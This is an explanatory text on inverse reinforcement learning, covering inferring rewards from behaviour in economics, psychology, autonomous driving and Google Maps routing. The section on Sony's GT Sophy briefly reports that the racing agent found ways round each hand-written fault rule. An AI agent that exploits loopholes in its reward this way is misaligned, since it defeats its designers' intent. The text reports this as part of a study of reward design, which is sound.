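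Rust had no data on running costs to check this against. The estimates also depend on the assumed shape of the cost curve. Rust tried several curves, and his statistical test couldn't reject any of them. An $RC$ of 9.8 means that Zurcher would replace a fresh engine about once in 17,000 months, which is too rare for any garage's records to show directly.

### Why the economists' formula matches maximum entropy

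Rust's choice probabilities follow the softmax formula of maximum entropy IRL, although his agent gets no entropy bonus. The reason lies in the hidden shocks. When they follow the bell-like but lopsided distribution that Rust assumed (a Gumbel distribution, with mean zero), the average shock to an action, on the occasions when the agent chooses it, is

$$E[\varepsilon(a) \mid a \text{ chosen}] = -\log \pi(a|s)$$

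An agent takes a rarely chosen action only when a hidden payoff strongly favours it. If Zurcher replaced engines at some mileage in 1 per cent of months, the hidden payoff in those months would average 4.6 units, or about $3,800. Averaging the hidden payoff over all the actions gives $-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, the entropy of the policy. The economist's agent therefore collects, on average, as much in hidden payoffs as the machine-learning agent receives in its entropy bonus, and both agents solve the same Bellman equation.

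The formulas match, but the explanations differ on what counts as a mistake. Rust interprets the replacement of an engine at low mileage as a sensible response to something Zurcher knew. Rawat and Rust point out that Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method treats the same kind of choice as a failure to optimise.

### Forecasts for a tax and a paywall

Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past records can't show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) used the cars Danish consumers owned and traded under the high tax to infer what those consumers want, then changed the tax in their model and calculated the new pattern of ownership and trade. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce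 carbon dioxide emissions.

Judging who would be better off requires an inferred reward that captures what people want, which is a higher standard than forecasting what they will do. If buyers neglect future fuel costs when they choose a car, the inferred reward will imply that they don't mind paying for fuel, and the estimate of their welfare will be wrong even if the model predicts their purchases well.

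Experiments provide a better check on the forecasts. Todd and Wolpin (2006) fitted a model to families who received no subsidy in a Mexican trial of school subsidies. The model accurately predicted how the subsidy changed the behaviour of the families who did receive it. Rawat and Rust report a similar success for a study of serialised fiction.

Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, analysed 15 months of reading and payment records from a platform that publishes stories in episodes. They used adversarial IRL and included the text of the chapters in the state. As an anchor, they used the option to stop reading, which has no immediate reward and no future value. The log-odds of reading on rather than stopping then give the full value of reading on. Subtracting the discounted value of the next episode gives the reward of the current one.

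For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and 90 per cent of readers go on to read episode 5, which gives log-odds of 2.2. If 80 per cent would then read episode 6, the chance to do so is worth $-\log 0.2 = 1.6$, and episode 5 itself has a reward of $2.2 - 0.9 \times 1.6 \approx 0.75$. If 95 per cent would read episode 6, that chance is worth 3.0 and episode 5 has a reward of about −0.5. In the second case, 90 per cent of readers still read episode 5, but they are putting up with a dull episode to reach a good one.

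Lee and colleagues found that two groups, readers who pay and readers who wait for free access, together did most of the reading and made nearly all the purchases. They then simulated other pricing policies. According to Rawat and Rust, giving away the weaker episodes and charging for the most engaging ones kept people reading and raised revenue. The inference relies on readers having accurate expectations of what comes next. A reader who wrongly expects a thrilling episode 6 will seem to enjoy episode 5 more than they do.

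### How people read each other's goals

Psychologists came to the inverse problem by a different route, because people solve it every day. Seeing someone cross a kitchen towards the kettle, we conclude that they want tea. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* that we do this by imagining how a sensible person would pursue each possible goal and asking which goal best fits the movements:

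$$\Pr(\text{goal} \mid \text{path}) \propto \Pr(\text{path} \mid \text{goal})\,\Pr(\text{goal})$$

The first term on the right comes from a softmax planner, as in Bayesian IRL. In one experiment, people watched an animated figure move through a simple maze with three marked goals and walls blocking some routes. When the film stopped partway, they rated how likely each goal was. A model in which the figure could change its goal had a correlation of about 0.97 with the average ratings, compared with roughly 0.8 for a model with one fixed goal. A much simpler rule, based only on the figure's latest movement, did almost as well as the better model, but it did clearly worse in a second experiment, in which viewers saw more of the path and then judged what the goal had been earlier on.

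The figure in these films had no goals, so the experiments can show how people infer goals but not whether they infer them correctly. The results suggest that people assume others plan sensibly, which most IRL methods also assume.

### Inferring altruism from a cooking game

Researchers can also use IRL to compare what different groups of people value. For *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to help more, because earlier research had found Latino culture to be more collectivist.

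The participants played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks in adjoining kitchens make onion soup. In the first of three one-minute rounds, the participant had the kitchen with the onions close to the stove. The other cook was a computer program, though participants didn't know this. It had to walk much further and called for help. The participant could put an onion on a counter between the kitchens, but this left less time for making soup. Latino participants shared 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered and White participants 0.14. The difference was statistically significant but less than half the standard deviation within either group.

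Oliveira and colleagues then cut the first-round recordings into 2,958 short trips, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it down. They fitted a reward to each group's trips with a neural-network version of maximum entropy IRL. On a scale where an onion in one's own pot is worth 1, the inferred value of the other cook having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. For comparison, this value was 1 for agents trained only on helpful trips and 0 for agents trained only on selfish ones.

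The researchers tested the rewards in six new kitchen layouts, and the reward from the Latino group favoured sharing more strongly in all of them. They also applied both rewards to a game about money, in which an agent repeatedly chooses whether to give one unit to a poorer agent. They decided by hand that onions correspond to money. The agent with the Latino group's values gave more often, as we would expect of any agent trained to put more weight on what the other agent has. Oliveira and colleagues leave for future research whether the people themselves would do the same. They mention that Maasai men played a trust game differently when a researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition, so values inferred in one game may not carry over to another.

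The word "cultural" calls for caution for other reasons too. Women made up 78 per cent of the White group and 52 per cent of the Latino group, and Oliveira and colleagues note that gender and political leaning may also have affected sharing. Participants received the same pay however many soups they made, so helping did not reduce their pay.

In the second round, the participants swapped kitchens, and the program helped half of them. Those it helped shared about twice as much in the third round as in the first, while the others hardly changed. Being helped may have made people care more about the other cook, but they may also have learned that players were expected to share, or begun to hope for something in return. An observer who assumes their beliefs stayed the same will attribute the whole change to altruism.

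### Walking to a closed café

A simpler case shows how much depends on beliefs. A woman can get a coffee next door, which is worth 4 to her, or walk to a café across town. The walk costs her 2, and the coffee there is worth some unknown amount $a$. One Monday she walks across town and finds the café closed, as it is every Monday. If she thought it would be open with probability $q$, and would go home without a coffee if it wasn't, her choice was sensible only if

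$$qa - 2 \ge 4, \qquad \text{or} \qquad a \ge \frac{6}{q}$$

| What the observer assumes | What the observer infers |
|---|---|
| She was sure the café was open | The coffee there is worth at least 6 to her |
| She thought it might be closed ($q = 0.5$) | The coffee there is worth at least 12 |
| She knew it was closed | She wasn't after coffee, and the walk is worth at least 4 |
| She knew it was closed, but slipped up | Very little about what she wants |

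An observer who assumes softmax choice can treat the walk as a slip even if it had no benefit. Going there was worth −2 and staying nearby was worth 4, so the odds against going are $e^6$, or about 400 to 1. One such slip is just about believable, but if she goes on four Mondays in a row, the odds against are about 26 billion to 1, and the observer will conclude that she enjoys the walk. But she may never have learned the opening hours, and that false belief would lead her to make the same mistake every Monday, whereas softmax choice allows only for occasional slips.

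We could find out by telling her that the café is closed on Mondays. If she wants the coffee, she will go next door, and if she likes the walk, she will set off anyway. Without such a test, the observer has to know either the belief or the reward to infer the other. Usually the observer assumes the belief, but in some settings the reward is better known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who could safely assume that a server wants to win the game. They used where the players aimed their serves to infer what the players believed about their chances, and concluded that distorted beliefs explained much of the poor play.

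A person's path sometimes reveals both what they believe and what they want. Baker and colleagues (2017) showed people films of a hungry student on a campus where three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, share two parking spots. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner of a building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers tend to conclude that the student wanted the Mexican truck, which never appears in the film. A model that infers beliefs and desires together reaches the same conclusion. The detour is informative because a student who already knew what was round the corner would have had no reason to look. But this inference also assumes that the student acts sensibly on their beliefs.

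### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases and false beliefs. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to split it into the planner $p$ and the reward $R$.

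Any reward function fits the person's behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and does exactly what the person does. Some ambiguity remains even when the demonstrator is perfectly rational, but an observer can reduce it by watching the demonstrator in other environments. That doesn't help when the person's planner is unknown, since a planner that ignores the reward can match their behaviour in every environment.

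An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. For the woman in the café example, all of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans sensibly, but has the opening hours wrong | Likes the coffee across town |
| Ignores the reward and does what she does | Zero for everything |
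| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Does what the first planner would do with the opposite reward | Dislikes the coffee across town |

Most people would choose the first row. Any program that contains a planner and a reward that fit her behaviour can also compute her policy by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more lines turn that policy into the second, third or fourth row. These rows are therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation, and may be shorter than the first row. The last row is the first with two minus signs added, which cancel out, so a preference for simplicity hardly distinguishes a woman who likes the coffee from one who dislikes it and acts against her own preferences.

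They then argue that the sensible explanation is much longer than the empty ones, because it has to describe a person's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planning would have to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann present this argument about length as a conjecture, since formally defining a sensible explanation would already solve most of the problem.

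The proofs leave some room for disagreement because they show only that the programs are close in length. When length is converted into probability in the usual way, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. In a programming language suited to describing agents that pursue goals, the two minus signs might add that many bits. This could count against the explanation that the woman gets everything backwards, but not against the empty explanations if they really are much shorter than the sensible one.

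### Adding assumptions about how people reason

People judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and suggest that a few might be enough to let us infer the rest from data.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) took this approach in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They inferred people's preferences together with their departures from ideal planning, including false beliefs and a weakness for immediate pleasures. In one of their examples, a person sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in to temptation.

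Suppose, in a similar case, that a person values a reward $t$ minutes away at $1/(1+t)$ of its full value, a pattern psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. A salad is worth 12 and a doughnut 6. The salad bar is 6 minutes away. A doughnut chain has one shop 3 minutes away in the other direction and another 4 minutes away on the road to the salad bar.

| Where the man is | Salad | Doughnut from the nearer shop | Doughnut on the way |
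|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 12/7 ≈ 1.7 | 6/4 = 1.5 | 6/5 = 1.2 |
| At the door of the second shop | 12/3 = 4 | – | 6 |

The man sets out for the salad and eats a doughnut. A planner with a constant discount factor who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, so the observer has evidence of temptation. This inference assumes that the two doughnut shops are equally good. Otherwise, the observer could explain the trip just as well as a preference for the farther one.

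Listing biases in advance works only for biases that someone has thought of. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the demonstrator's planner from data instead. They still needed a starting point, so they tried assuming that the demonstrator is close to rational, and separately tried training on some tasks where the reward is already known. Learning the planner could recover the reward more accurately than assuming the wrong planner. But they had to replace exact planning with an approximation that a neural network could learn, and this lost more accuracy than the learning gained.

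We can also use evidence besides the woman's choices. She might try the café door and look surprised, or we could ask her. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because what she says is also behaviour, and to learn from it we have to assume that people's words usually reflect what they think. Most of us would accept that assumption more readily than any formula for her choices.

### How far a wrong model of choice can mislead

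Zurcher's engines show how much an assumption about planning can matter with real data. Rust fitted his model twice, once with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 and once with zero, as if Zurcher cared only about the current month.

| Assumption about Zurcher | Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles | Extra monthly cost at 200,000 miles | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks far ahead | $2.17 | $87 | −6,055 |
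| Considers only this month | $78 | $3,100 | −6,062 |

The two versions' inferred running costs differ by a factor of 36. Someone who ignores the future will pay $8,000 for an engine only if the old one is very expensive to run now, whereas someone who looks ahead will pay it to avoid years of slightly higher bills. The two versions fit the 8,156 decisions almost equally well, but the difference was enough for Rust to reject the short-sighted one. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, reached the same conclusion after correcting an error in how the original program grouped the mileages. With the 1975 buses alone, the test narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold. Even a rough record of running costs would have settled the question more convincingly than the choices did.

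Steinhardt and Evans warn in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that a model with the wrong account of a person's information, biases or long-term plans can still predict their behaviour well, because the inferred reward shifts to make up for the error. Good predictions on the same kind of data are therefore weak evidence that the reward is right. The error shows up when someone uses the reward for another purpose, such as deciding what would make that person better off.

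In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which modelling errors are harmless, meaning that the inferred reward still leads to the same optimal policies as the true one. The softmax model does fairly well by this standard because it tolerates a demonstrator who doesn't follow the softmax formula, as long as the best action in each state is the most probable one. The woman who walks to the closed café every Monday fails this condition, since her most probable action is a bad one. A model that assumes perfect optimality doesn't tolerate such deviations, and none of the standard models can tolerate a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities in general.

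*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, a 2024 follow-up, shows that even a very small error in the discount factor can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Potential-based shaping helps explain why. A shaping term that cancels exactly at a discount factor of 0.90 leaves a remainder of $0.01 \times \Phi(s')$ at 0.91. If the potential differs by 1,000 between two states, the remainder differs by 10, which would outweigh the two-state agent's preference of 2.2 for being in B. This is a worst case, and an observer who restricts the reward to a few sensible features rules out many such potentials.

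In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023) proved that a small, carefully chosen bias in behaviour can make the error in the inferred reward as large as you like. This can happen when two very different rewards explain a person's choices almost equally well, because a slight change in the choices can then change which reward fits better. But they also proved that if the fit has a single, clearly defined peak, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Their experiments with simulated and human data supported this second result, which means that a better model of human choice should usually give a more accurate inferred reward, even if the model is never perfect.

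*Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates several kinds of irrational demonstrator. When the observer treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, the inferred reward could be worse than the observer's guess before seeing any behaviour. When the observer modelled the bias correctly, an irrational person could reveal more than a perfectly rational one. The man who gave in to the doughnut is an example. By setting out for the salad, he showed that he valued it at least 1.75 times as much as a doughnut, and by stopping on the way he showed that he valued it at most 3 times as much. If he had walked straight to the salad bar, we would have learned only that he valued it at least 3 times as much, with no upper limit.

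## Designers who can show good behaviour but not write it down

A designer who infers a reward to train a machine can check the result by watching how the machine behaves. Driving suits this approach because most people can judge it as passengers and many can demonstrate it.

Few drivers could write a reward function for driving. Abbeel and Ng said that they drove competently but couldn't confidently specify a reward for "driving well". They suggested that a driver's true reward might be personal happiness, but a program can't use that because it needs a number for each state of the road. According to Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, such a number would have to cover progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. The right balance among these also depends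 on whose interests count, and it may differ by region.

### Why recognising good driving isn't enough

A reward function for driving has to specify how much travel time, hard braking and crashes matter relative to one another, and passengers' judgments of whole drives only loosely determine this. Suppose a passenger prefers a 20-minute ride with no hard braking to a 19-minute ride with three hard stops. If every hard stop is equally bad, avoiding one is worth at least 20 seconds to this passenger, but it could be worth 21 seconds or ten minutes. The most important trade-offs involve crashes, which passengers rarely get to compare with anything.

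Even a single feature can be hard to measure. An obvious measure of a car's progress is the fraction of the route it completes. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average 0.5, but most passengers would rather have a trip cancelled than be left halfway to work.

Designers can get exchange rates by pricing everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so if an hour of travel is worth $20, one death counts as much as 580,000 hours of travel. The fright a passenger gets when the car brakes safely but late is harder to price.

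### What published driving rewards prefer

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and examined ten of them in detail, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them. They applied eight checks to the rewards. Failing any of the first five indicates a fault, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

| Check | What Knox and colleagues found |
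|---|---|
| Does the reward include hints about how to drive, as well as the desired outcomes? | 13 of 19 clearly did |
| Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Does it accept a reasonable risk of crashing? | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Does it encourage some unwanted behaviour? | No blatant cases, but one racing car always kept to the middle of the track |
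| Does it leave out something that matters? | All 10 did |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | No count given |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| Is the description of the task incomplete? | 9 of 10 were |

Hints in a reward function about how to drive can backfire. One reward function penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Potential-based shaping would have let designers add some hints safely, but none of the eight closely examined papers with such hints discussed any guarantee that its hints were safe.

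The second check compares a parked car with one that drives well for half its route and then crashes. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 for leaving the lane completely and 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway scores

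$$500 + 3 - 2 - 0.00002 \approx 501$$

A parked car scores 0 and a completed trip scores 1,003. The crash therefore scores much higher than staying parked, and wrecking the car lowers the score by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress.

Two rewards ranked the crash below the parked car, so Knox and colleagues asked how many crashes they would tolerate. One was for crossing an intersection. It gave 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful crossing took about four seconds and scored 0.8, a crash halfway scored −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit scored −1. If $p$ is the chance of success, driving and waiting are equally good when

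$$0.8p - 10.1(1-p) = -1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{-1+10.1}{0.8+1} \approx 5.1$$

Under this reward, driving scores better than not driving as long as the car gets across more than about five times for each crash. With crossings of about 20 metres, that is one crash every 110 metres. The strictest of the nine rewards set the threshold at about one kilometre per crash. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 travel about 2,000 times that distance per crash. The intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000, instead of 10, to set even that standard.

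These figures show what the rewards would favour, not how the trained cars drove. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. But a better learning algorithm would make the problem worse, because it would find more of the behaviour the reward favours.

### Tuning by trial and error

Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties low. A car that is just learning to drive crashes constantly, and with a realistic penalty it may learn that the best policy is not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a competent policy, or raising the penalty to its true value as the car improves.

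Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how engineers met this problem while tuning the reward for GT Sophy, an agent that races in the video game *Gran Turismo*. When they penalised every collision, whoever caused it, the agent braked too cautiously near other cars. When the penalties were very large, it pulled off the road, waited for everyone to pass and then drove alone. The engineers then tried to penalise only collisions that were the agent's fault. Race stewards can judge fault by watching, but the engineers didn't have enough judged examples to train a classifier, and the agent found ways round every rule they wrote by hand.

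The designers settled on a small penalty for any contact and a larger one for hitting a car from behind. On one track they added a third, for collisions that were probably the agent's fault. The small penalty no longer made the agent timid, because by then it drove better and had trained against better-behaved opponents. The right size for the penalty therefore depended on the agent's skill and its opponents as well as on what counts as fair racing.

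Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this kind of tuning in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They found that designers can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm, so that it works less well with another. They also watched experienced practitioners write rewards for a small grid world in which an agent must eat and drink, and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The practitioners tended to score each situation by how good it seemed, although the agent maximises its total reward over time. For example, a designer might give 1 point when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, and 0.5 when it is only hungry. An agent that stays by the water collects 0.5 at every step, so walking to the food may never be worthwhile.

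### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

Abbeel and Ng proposed that the designer demonstrate the task and leave the weights to a program. The designer still chooses the features. The program works with a policy's expected feature totals, which Abbeel and Ng discount and call feature expectations:

$$\mu(\pi) = E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, each total multiplied by its weight and added up. The program estimates the expert's totals, $\mu_E$, by averaging over the demonstrations. It then works as follows:

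1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights, with a combined length of at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin.
3. If that margin is no more than a small number $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, calculate its totals and go back to step 2.

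Suppose a car can drive in only three ways: racing, which scores 10 for speed and 0 for smoothness; crawling, which scores 0 and 10; and balanced, which scores 7 and 7. The expert drives in the balanced way, and the program starts with racing.

| Round | Policies found so far | Weights for speed and smoothness, up to scale | Expert's margin | Best policy for those weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Racing | −3 and 7 | 7.6 | Crawling |
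| 2 | Racing, crawling | 1 and 1 | 2.8 | Balanced |
| 3 | Racing, crawling, balanced | – | 0 | Stop |

The first guess at the reward function penalises speed, because the expert drove more slowly than the racing car. This guess produces a car that crawls, so the next one must score the expert's driving above both racing and crawling. Abbeel and Ng prove that this loop always ends, after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

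The guarantee that matching the expert's totals is enough follows from the way that the value depends on them. If a policy's totals are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, then for the expert's true weights $w^*$, whatever they are,

$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| \le \|w^*\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \le \varepsilon$$

So the expert would value the two policies almost equally. In the example, balanced driving would still be best even if the expert cared up to 2.3 times as much about smoothness as about speed, or the reverse. If the true reward also depends on something the features don't include, the learner's shortfall is at most proportional to the size of that part of the reward.

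But the guarantee applies only to the world the program trained in. Suppose a new road lets the car score 9 for speed and 5.5 for smoothness. Under the inferred weights, this totals 14.5, against 14 for balanced driving, so the car takes the road. An expert who cares twice as much about smoothness as about speed would score the road at 20 and balanced driving at 21, and so wouldn't take it.

When the loop stops, it has produced a set of policies, and for any weights at least one of them does nearly as well as the expert. Abbeel and Ng let the designer look through the set and choose one. The program can also pick a policy at random before each trip, with probabilities that make the average totals match the expert's, but this can produce strange driving. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) imagine a driver who covers 136 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges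 in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and driving in circles on that one. Maximum entropy IRL avoids this by spreading the miles over many trips.

### Driving styles and helicopters

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a simulated motorway where their car always travelled at 56 miles per hour, faster than all the others. It could use any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. One of them demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, and the program learned from 15 features describing the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in it. After 30 rounds they chose a policy by inspection.

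The learned policies resembled the demonstrations in all five styles, including one whose aim was to hit as many cars as possible. In that style the demonstrator spent 12 per cent of the time in collision and the learner 13 per cent, and the inferred reward gave collisions a positive weight. In the "nice" style, which put avoiding collisions first, the learner spent 0.01 per cent of the time in collision. The inferred rewards could not be compared with a true reward, so the evidence is how closely the learner's driving matched the demonstrator's.

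The inferred weights for nice driving would be dangerous if a designer took them literally. The weight is −0.077 for a collision and 0.032 for being in the right lane, so on these two features alone, a quarter of a second in the right lane offsets a tenth of a second in collision. The car still avoided collisions because it could always steer round the other cars, so even a small penalty was enough. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, although they found them intuitively sensible.

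The same approach later helped to fly a real helicopter. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues used a pilot's flights to learn how a model helicopter responds to its controls, then trained it to flip and roll. They adjusted the reward weights by hand rather than running the loop exactly as designed, because the weights it tried along the way were often unsafe to fly. This was still trial and error, but they used the pilot's flights to choose which way to change each weight, and they changed those for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot.

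### From Pittsburgh taxis to Google Maps

People choosing a route also trade off things they would struggle to weigh explicitly. An earlier study that Ziebart and colleagues cite found that only 35 per cent of 2,517 routes taken by 102 drivers were the fastest according to route-planning software. Ziebart and colleagues also asked 21 students to choose between seven routes for a familiar trip in six situations, such as rush hour or after snow, and no route got more than eight votes in any of them. Four commercial services recommended three different routes for the same trip.

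Ziebart and colleagues followed 25 taxi drivers for 12 weeks and used 22 features of roads and turns. They trained maximum entropy IRL on a fifth of the usable trips, then tested how well it predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. The predicted route covered 79 per cent of the distance the driver took, compared with 72 per cent for a model that always chose the fastest route. It matched at least nine-tenths of the trip in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for the fastest-route model.

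The best turn at a junction depends on the destination, so copying the taxi drivers' route choices into a complete table would take an entry for each pair of road segment and destination. Pittsburgh has 300,000 segments, so the table would have 90 billion entries. The reward function needs only 22 weights, and a route planner can use them even for a destination that no taxi visited. A neural network could compress the table, but it would still have to learn how the best turn changes with the destination.

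Google used the same advantage on a worldwide road network with about 200 million states. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) inferred a reward function from 110 million trips. Their method uses softmax choice for the first few steps and then assumes the driver takes the best remaining route, which saves much computation. They can then use the reward to score every road segment in advance and answer each request with an ordinary route-finding program.

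*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports an improvement of 16 to 24 per cent in the route match rate, which is how often the recommended route exactly matches the one the person took. For driving worldwide, the rate rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, about seven percentage points, or 16 per cent of the starting figure. The 24 per cent is for scooters and other two-wheelers. Detailed results for these cover only nine urban areas, where the rate rose from about 45 to 56 per cent.

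An exact match is a strict test, since one different side street counts as a failure. On a measure of how much the two routes overlap, the worldwide driving score rose from 0.69 to 0.72, or about 4 per cent. Neither measure shows that people arrived sooner or liked their routes more. The trips came from people using Google's navigation, so some drivers were probably following its suggestions. That would tend to favour the old system, which makes the improvement more impressive, but it also makes a match weak evidence of what a driver would have chosen unprompted. Barnes mentions benefits in live experiments with users but gives no figures.

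Results from the nine areas show where the improvement for driving came from.

| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | – | 40.3% |
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties, such as for U-turns | – | 42.7% |
| Learned weights for road features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Learned neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| Learned adjustment for each road link | 360 million | 49.3% |
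| Neural network and link adjustments together | 360 million | 50.3% |

All the learned rewards started from the hand-tuned one, so IRL improved a written reward rather than replacing it. Most of the improvement came from giving each link in the road network its own adjustment. The choice of IRL method mattered much less, since the best method beat the next best by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

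Some of these adjustments correct the map and have little to do with what drivers like. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because it had a gate, so Maps sent drivers on a long detour. The gate was almost never closed and people regularly drove through, so the program learned a large positive reward for that stretch of road. This helps drivers going to any destination beyond the gate. But if the owner started locking the gate, Maps would keep sending people there until the program had new data. Rewards learned in one region also predicted routes less well in others, and an adjustment for one road gives no information about a road in another city.

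### Rewards in cars that drive themselves

Self-driving systems have to choose steering and speed as well as a route, and designers have used several sources of reward for this. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Phan-Minh and colleagues at Motional inferred the reward from human driving. Their system proposes many short trajectories, removes the unsafe ones with hand-written rules, and scores the rest with the inferred reward. It drove a real car in Las Vegas traffic. The safety rules matter because careful drivers seldom crash, so their demonstrations can't show how heavily to penalise a crash.

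In the 2025 paper *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a simulated driver over 1.6 billion kilometres with a hand-written reward and no human driving data. The driver did better than earlier systems on three benchmarks. They varied the reward weights during training and gave the policy the current weights as input, so one policy learned many driving styles. A designer still has to choose the weights, but can do so after seeing the driving style each set produces.

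In *Poutine*, Rowe and colleagues trained a model to imitate human drivers by predicting their paths, then improved it with reinforcement learning on fewer than 500 scenes in which people had rated possible paths. The model won Waymo's 2025 challenge for driving from camera images. The ratings supplied a reward that might otherwise have been inferred from human driving, and they could cover bad paths that no careful driver would demonstrate.

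### When the demonstrator drives badly

A learner that matches a poor expert will tend to drive poorly too. A softmax model of choice allows for an expert's occasional lapses, and designers can remove bad data. Ziebart and colleagues discarded about 30 per cent of their taxi trips because they were too short, too noisy or went round in circles. Google had specialists clean its trip data, but Barnes and colleagues still expect their reward to include some things travellers don't want.

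Several demonstrations can reveal what the demonstrator was trying to do if the mistakes vary between them. In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (2008), Coates, Abbeel and Ng took a helicopter pilot's repeated attempts at the same stunt, aligned them in time, and estimated the path the pilot intended. The helicopter then flew some stunts better than the pilot had. The method works less well for mistakes the pilot repeats, since those look intended.

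Another approach is to ask someone to rank the demonstrations. Brown, Goo and colleagues did this in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). They looked for a reward whose total, $R(\tau)$, is higher for the better of two demonstrations, using the softmax formula:

$$\Pr(\tau_2 \text{ ranks above } \tau_1) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_2)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}}$$

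Suppose a driver makes three trips, with four, three and two hard stops, and a passenger ranks them from worst to best in that order. A car trained to match the driver's average would make three hard stops per trip. A reward inferred from the ranking would give hard stops a negative weight, so a car trained on it would try to make none, which the driver never managed. In simulated robot tasks and Atari games, Brown and colleagues' agents often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration.

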